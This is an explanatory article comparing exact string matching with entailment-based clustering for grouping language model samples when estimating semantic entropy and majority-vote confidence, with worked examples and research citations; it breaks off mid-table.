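# Exact string matching versus entailment-based clustering for grouping equivalent language model outputs

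## Why group a model's outputs by meaning?

Exact string matching and entailment-based clustering are two ways of deciding whether two language model outputs give the same answer. Researchers need to decide this because they often measure how sure a model is by asking it the same question several times and checking how far the answers agree. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one at random, so repeated runs on one question can produce different texts, called samples. Agreement among the samples shows that most of the model's probability is on one answer rather than spread over several.

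But agreement between texts is not the same as agreement between answers. Suppose someone asks a small model ten times for the capital of Australia, then ten times for the home town of Canberra's first postmaster.

| Capital of Australia | Samples | Postmaster's home town | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | Goulburn | 3 |
| Canberra. | 2 | Yass | 2 |
| It's Canberra. | 2 | Bathurst | 2 |
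| The capital is Canberra. | 1 | Cooma | 1 |
| Sydney | 2 | Albury | 2 |

Both sets of answers contain five distinct strings in the same proportions, so any measure of disagreement based on string counts gives the two questions the same score. But eight of the ten answers to the first question name Canberra and differ only in a full stop or a few extra words, while the answers to the second name five different towns. A string-based score therefore overstates the model's uncertainty about Australia's capital, because it treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers.

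The remedy is to sort the samples by meaning before measuring how much they disagree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed this for answers to factual questions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) then used it to detect confabulations, its term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have produced a different answer. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

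Two outputs are semantically equivalent if they have the same meaning as answers to the same prompt. "Paris" on its own is not a statement, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, but in reply to a question about the capital of France it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." A cluster is a set of outputs that a test has grouped as equivalent. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, so a perfect test would put every output in exactly one cluster, though practical tests only approximate this.

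Grouping methods can go wrong in two ways. A wrong split puts equivalent outputs in different clusters, which makes the model look less certain than it is. For example, when Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a television service, their method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", though the difference probably did not matter to the question. A wrong merge puts outputs that differ in meaning or effect into one cluster, which hides real disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the same Oxford research group, OATML, describes a case where the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system", although the question asked which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

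### From clusters to a score

The procedure is to sample several answers to a question, cluster them, and compute a number from the clusters. Ten samples per question is a common choice. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to twenty and saw no significant improvement beyond ten, and OATML considers about five enough. Farquhar and colleagues also drew one separate answer with almost no randomness and took it as the model's best answer. They graded that answer for correctness and used the other samples only to measure uncertainty.

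The number that both papers compute is semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution of samples over clusters:

SE = − Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over all clusters c

Here p(c) is the probability of cluster c. The entropy is zero if every sample falls into one cluster, and it grows as the probability spreads over more clusters.

The two versions of semantic entropy differ in how they calculate p(c). In the probability-weighted version, a sample's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and p(c) is the sum of these probabilities over the distinct samples in the cluster. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with three answers to the question about France, "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 (with natural logarithms) if the three answers are treated separately, and falls to 0.33 when the first two share a cluster with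 probability 0.9. If the second answer had been "Rome", the entropy would have stayed at 0.94 because all three answers would have remained in separate clusters.

A long text has a low probability merely because that probability is a product of many factors below one. When applying the formula to real samples, Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them. They also rescale the cluster probabilities to sum to one, since a handful of samples never covers everything the model might have written. The 2023 paper estimated the entropy with a plain average of the clusters' log-probabilities, while the 2024 paper weights each one by the cluster's probability. OATML reports that this change gave much better results.

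The discrete version uses counts instead of token probabilities. If n(c) of M samples fall into cluster c, then p(c) = n(c)/M. For the ten answers about Australia, the entropy is 1.56 when clustering by string and 0.50 when clustering by meaning. For the postmaster's home town, it is 1.56 either way. Counting needs only the model's text, so Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities they could not obtain at the time. The largest possible entropy, log M, depends on the number of samples, so *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by log M to get a score between 0 and 1. The Australian question then scores 0.68 by string and 0.22 by meaning.

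The majority-vote share is a simpler score based on the same clusters. It is the fraction of samples in the largest cluster. It comes from self-consistency, a method that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to make models more accurate. They had a model work through each problem 40 times, extracted the final answer from every attempt and returned the most frequent one. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of attempts agreeing with the winning answer closely tracked accuracy, and suggested using it to estimate uncertainty. The answers to their problems came from a fixed set, which made them easy to compare. They noted that extending the method to open text would require a good measure of whether two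 outputs agree.

Later work has filled that gap with the same tests used for semantic entropy. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, to decide which samples match the main answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) prefers the vote share to semantic entropy because it avoids the computation needed for explicit clustering. That saves some comparisons, but the method still needs a way to decide which samples match the leading answer. In the Australian example, the share is 0.8 by meaning and 0.3 by string. The share also ignores how the remaining samples are divided. If eight of ten samples match, the share is 0.8 whether or not the other two agree with each other, but the entropy is 0.50 if they agree and 0.64 if they differ.

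### What the scores are for

The simplest use of the score is to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. A system can also refuse to answer when the score passes a threshold, search for documents before trying again, or hand the question to another model.

More is at stake when the output is a function call, a structured output that names a function and its arguments for software to execute. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger et al., 2026) discusses calls that transfer money or delete data. A warning after such a call has run is too late, so the system has to compute an uncertainty score first and withhold the call if it is too uncertain. On requests that needed several calls chosen from several functions, refusing the least certain 30% raised accuracy on the remainder from 79% to 86%. The score was based on the token probabilities of a single output,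 so this result is evidence for abstaining, not for clustering in particular. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong call is compared with a refusal.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct output as more certain than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score that ranks at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.0. For example, a model might answer three questions correctly, with semantic entropies of 0.00, 0.33 and 0.69, and two incorrectly, with entropies of 0.50 and 1.56. The correct answer has the lower entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, all except 0.69 against 0.50, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Because only the order counts, a clustering error affects AUROC only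 when it moves a correct answer past an incorrect one or the reverse. If a wrong split raised the first question's entropy from 0.00 to 0.69, one more pair would be out of order and the AUROC would drop to 0.67.

Grouping by meaning raised AUROC considerably in the 2024 experiments. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for the entropy of the unclustered texts. The number of clusters alone also helps predict whether an answer is correct. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.89 distinct meanings among ten samples when the model's answer was correct and 3.89 when it was wrong. That count had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy.

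### Agreement is not correctness

These scores measure a model's consistency with itself, so even a perfect clustering test can't make them a measure of truth. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample and get an entropy of zero, the same score as a model that consistently gives the correct answer. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this their main objection to the whole family of methods. They want researchers to move to methods trained or checked against known correct answers.

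Disagreement between samples is a poor signal for errors that every sample repeats. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on errors that every sample repeated. Althoubi's own experiment ran Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincided. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The models made fewer errors with reasoning, but the errors that remained were harder to detect from disagreement.

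The vote share has the same weakness. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models and had another model sort them by meaning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6's largest cluster held 83.5% of the samples on average, but the model answered only 48.2% of the questions correctly. A little of that gap is a statistical artefact, because the largest cluster's share tends to come out too high when it is measured on the same samples used to pick that cluster. When the team picked the cluster on one half of the samples and measured its share on the other half, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank only from 0.353 to 0.345, so nearly all of it was real agreement on wrong answers.

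The scores are still useful. Farquhar and colleagues counted repeated errors against semantic entropy, which still reached an AUROC of 0.790. This suggests that a large share of the errors models made at the time were arbitrary. The share may well be lower for newer reasoning models.

### The test and the scoring rule

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, write every method of this kind as U = F(S). S is a table of results from a comparison test applied to each pair of samples, and F is a scoring rule that turns the table into a single number U. Semantic entropy and the vote share are scoring rules. More elaborate rules treat S as a network and measure how disconnected it is. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) similarly separates the equivalence relation that partitions the responses from the estimators that work on the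 resulting distribution.

Hoche and colleagues argue that the equivalence test is what limits existing methods, and they trained a replacement for it. Substituting it into those methods improved the result in 120 of 126 settings, and the best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Hoche and colleagues were evaluating their own test, but a comparison by Ye and colleagues is consistent with their argument. Ye and colleagues kept the clusters fixed and switched the scoring rule from probability-weighted to discrete semantic entropy, which changed the average AUROC by no more than 0.01 on any of ten sets of function-calling tasks.

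Exact matching and mutual entailment can each serve as the test, and any rule that works on clusters can use the clusters from either one. If the samples and the formula stay the same, any difference in the score comes only from the test. In the capital of Australia example, the score is 1.56 with exact matching and 0.50 with an entailment test that makes no mistakes.

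## How does each method decide that two outputs are the same?

Suppose a model answers the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" five times. The table lists the answers in order and shows where each method clusters them. The entailment column assumes a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Order | Answer | Exact matching | Entailment clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Percy Shelley | A | A |
| 2 | Mary Shelley | B | B |
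| 3 | mary shelley | C | B |
| 4 | Mary Shelley | B | B |
| 5 | Mary Shelley wrote it. | D | B |

Exact matching groups these five answers into four clusters, and entailment clustering groups them into two. Their discrete semantic entropy is therefore 1.33 with exact matching and 0.50 with entailment clustering.

### Exact matching

Exact matching compares the text of the outputs rather than their tokens, because a model can sometimes build the same word from different tokens. The program goes through the outputs one at a time, using a lookup table that links each distinct string to a cluster. If an output's text is already in the table, the program adds the output to that cluster. Otherwise, it creates a new cluster and adds the text to the table.

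In the example, "Percy Shelley" starts cluster A and "Mary Shelley" starts cluster B. The third answer has lower-case initials, so it matches neither and starts cluster C. The fourth answer is identical to the second and joins cluster B. The fifth, "Mary Shelley wrote it.", starts cluster D. Shuffling the answers could change the cluster letters but not which answers are grouped together.

Exact matching treats two outputs as the same only if every character matches. A difference as small as a trailing space, a line break, a final full stop or a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one puts them in separate clusters. Python treats `borrow(title="Frankenstein")`, `borrow(title='Frankenstein')` and `borrow(title = "Frankenstein")` as the same function call, but exact matching puts them in three clusters. Ye and colleagues, who used exact matching to cluster function calls, mention that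 extra whitespace and reordered arguments change a call's form but not its meaning. A program can remove some such differences before comparing the strings. Lower-casing, for instance, would move "mary shelley" into cluster B.

Exact matching compares strings without using the question or any model of language. Nearly all its errors are wrong splits, where it puts outputs with the same meaning in different groups. It wrongly merges outputs only when the string they share is ambiguous, such as "Georgia" (the country or the US state) in reply to a question about someone's birthplace.

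### What an entailment model learns

Entailment-based clustering compares the meanings of outputs rather than their characters. It usually does this with an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true, "contradiction" means that it must be false, and "neutral" covers everything else.

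Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a neural network for reading text, whose final training was on MultiNLI (MNLI), a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe building the collection with premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. These became the examples of entailment, neutral and contradiction.

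MNLI's crowdworkers were told to rely on the premise and their knowledge of the world, so "entailment" in MNLI is looser than logical proof. It is also partly a matter of opinion. Four more workers labelled each pair in the test and development sets, and all five labels agreed for only 58.2% of those pairs.

Short answers to questions look rather different from this training material. Premises in MNLI average 22 words, and Williams and colleagues left out formulae, lists and any sentence of fewer than eight characters, so "Paris" would have been too short to serve as a premise. Hoche and colleagues argue that this mismatch leads entailment models to separate short and long forms of the same answer. When they paired a model's correct full-sentence answers with the bare names that answer the same questions, the average similarity was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

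### Why the test runs in both directions

One text can entail another without the reverse being true. In one MNLI pair, the premise is that an air traffic controller in Boston received a third transmission from the aircraft American 11 at 8:34. The hypothesis describes the same transmission but leaves out the time. The premise entails the hypothesis, but not the reverse, because the time can't be inferred from the hypothesis.

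Entailment clustering runs the judge twice, swapping premise and hypothesis, and treats two answers as the same only if the label is "entailment" both times. The method of Farquhar and colleagues separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" because the full date entails the year, but not vice versa. If entailment in one direction were enough, a vague answer would match every specific answer that implies it, so "1998" would match both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998".

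### Why the question goes in with the answers

A bare name such as "Mary Shelley" is a statement only as a reply to a question, so Kuhn and colleagues put the question before each answer. For the second and fifth answers in the example, the judge receives "Who wrote *Frankenstein*? Mary Shelley", then a special separator, then "Who wrote *Frankenstein*? Mary Shelley wrote it." The second run reverses the order of the two texts. Including the question also makes clear what "it" refers to.

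For a question q and two answers a and b, the whole test is

same(a, b) = 1 if (q + a) ⊨ (q + b) and (q + b) ⊨ (q + a), and 0 otherwise

Here q + a is the question followed by the answer, and ⊨ means that the judge's label is "entailment".

Some researchers leave the question out. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) gave a newer DeBERTa model only the answers and compared its clusters with a person's grouping of the same answers. On questions that had drawn answers with several different meanings, DeBERTa agreed with the person on 85% of pairs, while a prompted language model that saw the question agreed on 84%. The researchers therefore chose the cheaper DeBERTa model. Because they compared two different models, the result does not show how much the question would help either one.

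### The greedy procedure

A program could run this test on every pair of answers. The procedure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced saves work by comparing each new answer with only one member of each cluster, its representative:

1. The first answer opens a cluster and becomes its representative.
2. The judge compares the next answer with the representative of the oldest cluster, in both directions.
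3. If both labels are "entailment", the answer joins that cluster and the program moves on to the next answer.
4. If not, the judge compares the answer with the representative of the next cluster, and so on through the clusters.
5. If no representative matches, the answer opens a new cluster and becomes its representative.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until every answer has a cluster. This procedure is greedy, meaning that it never moves an answer to a different cluster after assigning it.

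In the *Frankenstein* example, "Percy Shelley" starts cluster A. The judge compares "Mary Shelley" with it and finds no entailment, so "Mary Shelley" starts cluster B. The third answer, "mary shelley", joins cluster B because it and "Percy Shelley" do not entail each other, but it and "Mary Shelley" do. The last two answers join cluster B for the same reason. The judge compares the fourth answer even though it is identical to the second, unless the program checks for identical strings first.

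Farquhar and colleagues point out that a new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each cluster, because if it means the same as one member, it means the same as all of them. They use the first member, though any would do.

The pseudocode in Kuhn and colleagues' paper has no instruction to stop once an answer has joined a cluster. An implementation that follows it literally opens a new cluster for every answer, including those already placed in one. The text of the 2024 paper makes clear that an answer should get its own cluster only if it matches none of the existing ones.

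*Propaganda AI* (2025), which clusters model responses to study how their meanings diverge, arranges the loops differently. Its program takes the first response that has no cluster, starts one for it, and compares it with every later response. If a later response matches, the printed code moves it to the new cluster, even if it already belonged to another. A response that matches two representatives therefore ends up in the newer cluster, but in the five steps above it would stay in the older one. With a perfect judge, the two versions would give the same result because no response could match two representatives.

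### Which judge, and how strict?

The judge can also be a general-purpose language model. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model the question and two possible answers, and asked it to reply with one of the three labels to show whether the first answer semantically entails the second. They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its labels agreed well with human raters' labels. For checking individual claims in biographies, where the texts were shorter, they chose DeBERTa because it gave a higher AUROC on their training examples.

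A prompted model outputs text, which the program must convert to a label. The code in *Propaganda AI*, which uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge, searches the reply for the word "entailment". This works as long as the model follows the instructions, but the code would also count a reply such as "This is not entailment" as entailment. The code stores each decision, so a repeated comparison gets the same label without another call to the model.

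The strict rule requires entailment in both directions. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers are the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They did this because DeBERTa missed slightly more cases of entailment than the GPT models did.

| Label in one direction | Label in the other | Strict rule | Looser rule |
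|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Same | Same |
| Entailment | Neutral | Different | Same |
| Neutral | Neutral | Different | Different |
| Contradiction | Any label | Different | Different |

The looser rule would remove the wrong split by putting "1998" and "1 October 1998" in one cluster, if the judge labels the inference from the year to the full date as neutral. But it would also group "1998" with "5 March 1998", so two conflicting dates can end up in the same cluster because each matches the vaguer answer.

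The looser rule relies on the judge to recognise contradictions, which requires checking each pair in both directions. In principle one direction would be enough, because if A contradicts B then B contradicts A. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested this symmetry in entailment models built on BERT, an older relative of DeBERTa. When a model labelled a pair as a contradiction in one direction, it chose a different label in the other about 60% of the time. The pairs were image captions, which are unlike competing answers to one question, so the rate for answers could be quite different.

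### Why the order of the answers can matter

A test sorts answers into clusters without any ambiguity if it is an equivalence relation. Such a relation has three properties:

- It is reflexive, so every answer matches itself.
- It is symmetric, so if A matches B, then B matches A.
- It is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

Exact matching is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, because a string is identical to itself and two strings that are identical to a third are identical to each other. The order of the answers therefore never changes the clusters.

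Mutual entailment, the strict rule, would also be an equivalence relation if the judge were perfect. It is symmetric with any deterministic judge because it requires "entailment" in both directions. With an imperfect judge, it may not be transitive, because the judge labels each pair separately and its labels can be inconsistent across pairs. The looser rule isn't transitive even with a perfect judge. It matches "1 October 1998" with "1998" and "1998" with "5 March 1998", but not the two full dates, which contradict each other.

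The strict rule can have the same problem when answers overlap in meaning. Suppose a model's three answers about when a factory opened are "in the late 1890s", "around 1900" and "in the early 1900s". A judge might reasonably accept "around 1900" as equivalent to each of the other two, but not accept those two as equivalent to each other. The greedy procedure then produces different clusters depending on which answer comes first.

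| First answer | Clusters | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1900 | All three together | 0 |
| In the late 1890s | Late 1890s with around 1900; early 1900s alone | 0.64 |
| In the early 1900s | Early 1900s with around 1900; late 1890s alone | 0.64 |

If "around 1900" comes first, it becomes the representative and the other two answers join it. If one of the others comes first, "around 1900" joins that answer and the third forms its own cluster. The answers and the judge's decisions are the same in every row, so the order alone explains why the entropy is 0 or 0.64. A user can check for this problem by shuffling the samples, clustering them again and seeing whether the entropy changes.

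Kuhn and colleagues write in an appendix that their test is slightly "soft", in that it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. It is therefore not strictly transitive, and the clusters might depend on the order of the comparisons. They suggest that future clustering algorithms could improve this, but they did not find it to be a noticeable problem in practice, since equivalence usually appeared clear-cut when they inspected the outputs. They do not report how often reordering changed the clusters. Their questions also came from a trivia set and a reading-comprehension set, where many answers are names or short phrases, and two such answers tend to be plainly the same or plainly different. Approximate dates, overlapping categories and longer explanations leave more room for borderline decisions.

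Direct tests of entailment models suggest that the concern is real, though the models tested are older ones. Li and colleagues wrote down four rules that the labels of any three sentences must obey. One is transitivity: if the first sentence entails the second and the second entails the third, the first must entail the third. The other three involve the neutral and contradiction labels. They checked the rules on 100,000 sets of three image captions. A BERT model trained on MNLI broke at least one rule in 17.5% of the sets to which any of the rules applied. That figure covers all four rules, so it does not measure how often mutual entailment in particular fails to be transitive. Extra training that penalised inconsistent labels removed most of the violations without any new human labels.

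*Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) tested entailment models on chains of inference built on verbs such as "know". For example, "Jo knew that a boy was running" entails "a boy was running", which entails "a child was running". A model that can make each inference should also be able to infer the last statement directly from the first, but the models tested did not do this consistently.

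### Other ways to form the clusters

Changing how the program uses the judge's decisions can reduce the effect of order. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of how varied the claims in models' outputs are, lets a claim join a cluster if it matches any member, not just a fixed representative. In the factory example, this gives a single cluster in four of the six possible orders. The answers still split if "around 1900" comes last, because the other two have already started separate clusters and the procedure never merges clusters. Matching any member can also make clusters too broad, since each new member is one more claim that later claims can match. The study adds a final step that breaks up larger clusters.

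*HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in models that answer questions about images, produces clusters that do not depend on the order of the answers. It links every pair of answers that entail each other, then puts two answers in the same cluster whenever a chain of links connects them. This makes the grouping transitive, so the three factory answers would form one cluster in any order. One mistaken link can join two large groups, so *HEDGE* also uses the contradiction labels to keep answers with opposite meanings apart.

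Some scoring rules avoid the problem by not forming clusters. Hoche and colleagues describe one called kernel language entropy, which keeps the judge's probability of entailment for each pair instead of a yes or no. It treats these probabilities as the strengths of links in a network and computes an entropy from the whole network. "Around 1900" can then be close to both of its neighbours without the program having to choose between them.

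## When is exact matching an adequate stand-in for sameness of meaning?

Exact matching is simpler than entailment-based clustering, so it is the natural choice wherever its errors do no harm. Nearly all of those errors put answers with the same meaning into different groups, because identical answers to the same question almost always mean the same thing.

Exact matching of answer letters works only if the question, including the order of its options, is the same each time. In *Anchor and Check*, a study of when software can act on a model's answer without human review, Chejarla (2026) asked some multiple-choice questions a second time with the options in reverse order. The letter B then stood for a different option, so the program had to translate each letter back to the original order before comparing it with the first answer.

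### How much of the entropy is wording?

Wrong splits add a definite amount to the entropy. Suppose each string has exactly one meaning. The probability of a string s with meaning m is then p(s) = p(m) × p(s | m), where p(s | m) is the share of that meaning's probability that falls on this particular wording. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all strings gives the chain rule for entropy:

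H(strings) = H(meanings) + Σ p(m) H(wordings of m), summed over all meanings m

The left side is the entropy that exact matching produces. The first term on the right is the semantic entropy that a perfect test would produce. The second, the wording term, is the average entropy of the wording within a meaning. The wording term can't be negative, so exact matching can overstate semantic entropy but never understate it. The same inequality is the first lemma in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024), which extends information theory to messages that have synonyms.

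Suppose a model answers ten times how many bones an adult human has.

| Meaning | Wording | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 206 | 206 | 4 |
| 206 | 206 bones | 2 |
| 206 | Two hundred and six | 1 |
| 206 | There are 206. | 1 |
| 208 | 208 | 1 |
| 208 | 208 bones | 1 |

The two meanings have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.50. Within the first meaning, the wordings have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.21. Within the second, two wordings have shares of 1/2 each, which gives 0.69. The wording term is 0.8 × 1.21 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 1.11. Adding the semantic entropy gives 1.61, the same as the entropy computed directly from the six strings. More than two thirds of the exact-matching score comes from differences in wording.

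The chain rule works in the other direction for a test whose only errors are wrong merges. Each cluster then contains one or more complete meanings, and the semantic entropy equals the entropy over clusters plus the average entropy of the meanings within each cluster, so the test can only understate uncertainty. A test that merges everything gives an entropy of 0 for every question, including the bones question. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found close to this result when an entailment model compared programs.

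A test that makes both kinds of error can overestimate the entropy, underestimate it, or get it right by accident. Suppose a faulty judge groups "206", "206 bones" and the two answers of 208, and puts the other two answers in a second cluster. The clusters contain eight and two samples, which gives the correct entropy of 0.50. A realistic average entropy is therefore weak evidence that a test groups answers correctly.

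McCabe and colleagues show that discrete semantic entropy tends to be too low with about ten samples, because rare meanings don't turn up. In their simplest model, the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest is expected to appear less than once in ten samples. They note that frequently splitting equivalent answers by mistake pushes the entropy up, so the final estimate need not be too low. But the two errors can cancel only on average, because when a question's answers all have the same meaning but many wordings, there are no missing meanings to offset the wrong splits.

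### When does the wording term do no harm?

An inflated score can still rank questions correctly, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. If differences in wording raise every question's score by the same amount under exact matching, the AUROC stays the same.

The table shows four questions, each with ten samples. In the fourth column, every question has a wording term of 0.61, but in the last column only the first question has one. The answer to that question is a date, which the model writes day first in seven samples and month first in three.

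| Model's answer | Samples per meaning | Semantic entropy | Same wording term everywhere | Wording varies only for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (a date) | 10 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Correct | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Wrong | 8, 2 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| **AUROC** | | **1.00** | **1.00** | **0.75** |

Total wording variation is four times as large in the fourth column as in the last, but it does damage only in the last, where the single wording term moves a correct answer past a wrong one.

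The harm therefore comes from a wording term that varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness. For example, a date can be written in many ways, a person's name in a few and a chemical symbol in only one. Exact matching might rank answers well within dates and within symbols, but do badly when one threshold has to cover both. Ye and colleagues similarly point out that, more generally, the AUROC on a mixture of tasks can be lower than on any of the tasks separately.

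The wording term can also be so large that the entropy no longer reflects differences in meaning. The entropy of ten samples is at most log 10, or 2.30. If every sample is worded differently, exact matching gives 2.30 for every question, whether or not the answers agree in meaning, and the AUROC is 0.5. This is likely with long free-form answers.

In principle, variation in wording could also help indicate whether an answer is correct. A model might phrase its answer less consistently when it is wrong, for example by adding a qualification or a first name in only some samples. A perfect test of meaning would discard this information.

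Even when the ranking stays the same, changing the test of sameness requires choosing a new threshold using scores from the new test. In the table, a threshold of 0.4 on semantic entropy separates the correct answers from the wrong ones, but with the constant wording term added, the threshold has to be about 1.0.

### What does each kind of error cost?

Suppose a system withholds any answer whose entropy exceeds 1.0. With exact matching, the bones question scores 1.61, so the system withholds "206" even though eight of the ten samples agree on it. The result is an unnecessary refusal, a few minutes of a reviewer's time, or a call to a larger model. With a test that merges everything, the score is 0 whatever the samples contain, so the system always answers and the user gets no warning when the answer is wrong.

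At a fixed threshold, splitting equivalent outputs makes a system too cautious, and merging outputs that differ in meaning makes it too permissive. Which is worse depends on the application, but someone can see and investigate an unnecessary refusal, whereas an error that passes because of a wrong merge looks the same as a confident correct answer.

Wrong splits can also let errors through when the number of refusals is fixed instead of the threshold. Suppose a reviewer has time to check two of the four answers in the table. When the answers are ranked by semantic entropy, the two wrong ones come first, and the reviewer catches both. In the last column, the wrong split puts the correct date second, so the reviewer checks the date and one of the wrong answers goes out unchecked.

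Some systems act only if all the samples agree, and this rule is especially sensitive to wording. Suppose a model is certain of an answer but uses its usual phrasing only 95% of the time. Five samples will all have that phrasing about 77% of the time, and ten samples about 60%. In Chejarla's experiments with this rule, going from five samples to ten reduced the share of questions handled automatically from 72.5% to 67.6%, and the error rate among those questions from 7.9% to 6.3%. The extra samples caught more errors, but each one also added a chance that different wording would block a correct answer.

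Grouping errors can do more harm in a majority vote, because the clusters determine the answer as well as the confidence. Suppose a model is asked ten times which river flows through Verona. The correct answer is the Adige.

| Answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| Adige | 2 |
| The Adige | 2 |
| Po | 3 |
| Arno | 3 |

When answers are grouped by meaning, the Adige wins with four votes. Exact matching splits those votes between "Adige" and "The Adige", so the Po and the Arno tie for first place and the system returns a wrong answer. A test that correctly groups those two strings but also merges the Po with the Arno would be worse, because the wrong answers would win with six votes and a vote share of 0.6, higher than the 0.4 that the correct grouping gives. A wrong split never raises the share of the largest cluster and a wrong merge never lowers it, but either can change the winner.

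### Which outputs meet the condition?

The wording term is zero when every meaning has only one possible string. Multiple-choice questions come closest, because once a program has extracted the option letter, there is nothing left to paraphrase and an entailment model could only add mistakes. But a perfect test of sameness doesn't make the score a good detector of errors. Chejarla found that when a model's most likely answer was wrong, a random sample from the same model matched it 72% of the time on MMLU and 77% on ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice questions. The rate was 41% on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions with no options. Wrong answers coincide more easily when there are only a few options.

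The same number can be written in many ways, but a program can read each form and compare the values directly. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* extracted the final number from each solution to the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, then clustered the numbers with an entailment model. The resulting entropy predicted a small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. The experiment did not test a direct numerical comparison, so the result doesn't show that the entailment model helped.

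A fixed output format can remove much of the variation. Chejarla prompts the model to give its answer on one line and its confidence on another, then compares only the answer lines. After the model was asked once to restate badly formatted answers, only 0.18% of the main answers remained unreadable. Function calls also have a nearly fixed format, though their arguments can come in different orders.

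A format meant to make exact matching possible should constrain only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, models told to reply with just the final number could not write out the steps of harder sums, and a larger model lost most of its advantage over a smaller one. Letting the models show their work and then extracting the last number solved the problem.

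Extracting the answer from each output before clustering can matter as much as the choice between exact matching and entailment. In the same project, a small model was asked about the capital of Australia, and most of its samples correctly named Canberra, but several added invented details about the city's region, history or statistics. The entailment model correctly classified the short answers as not entailing the longer ones, and the normalised entropy reached its maximum of 1.0. The fix was to cut each output down to the answer before clustering. That is appropriate when only the capital matters, but if the system will show the user the whole text, extraction hides real disagreement about the invented details.

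Short factual answers, such as names and places, don't come from a closed set or follow a fixed format, but their wording often varies little. Researchers also grade them differently from letters and numbers. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compares multiple-choice and mathematical answers directly with the answer key, but uses GPT-4o to judge whether short answers to TriviaQA questions match the reference. In an earlier check on 336 TriviaQA questions, GPT-4o agreed with human graders 97% of the time.

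### How can a program clean up the text first?

Normalised exact matching cleans up each output by fixed rules, then compares the results. The right rules depend on the type of answer. The table lists Chejarla's rules, with illustrative pairs that each rule could merge rightly and wrongly. JSON is a text format that organises data into named fields.

| Type of answer | Clean-up and comparison | Correct merge | Possible wrong merge |
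|---|---|---|---|
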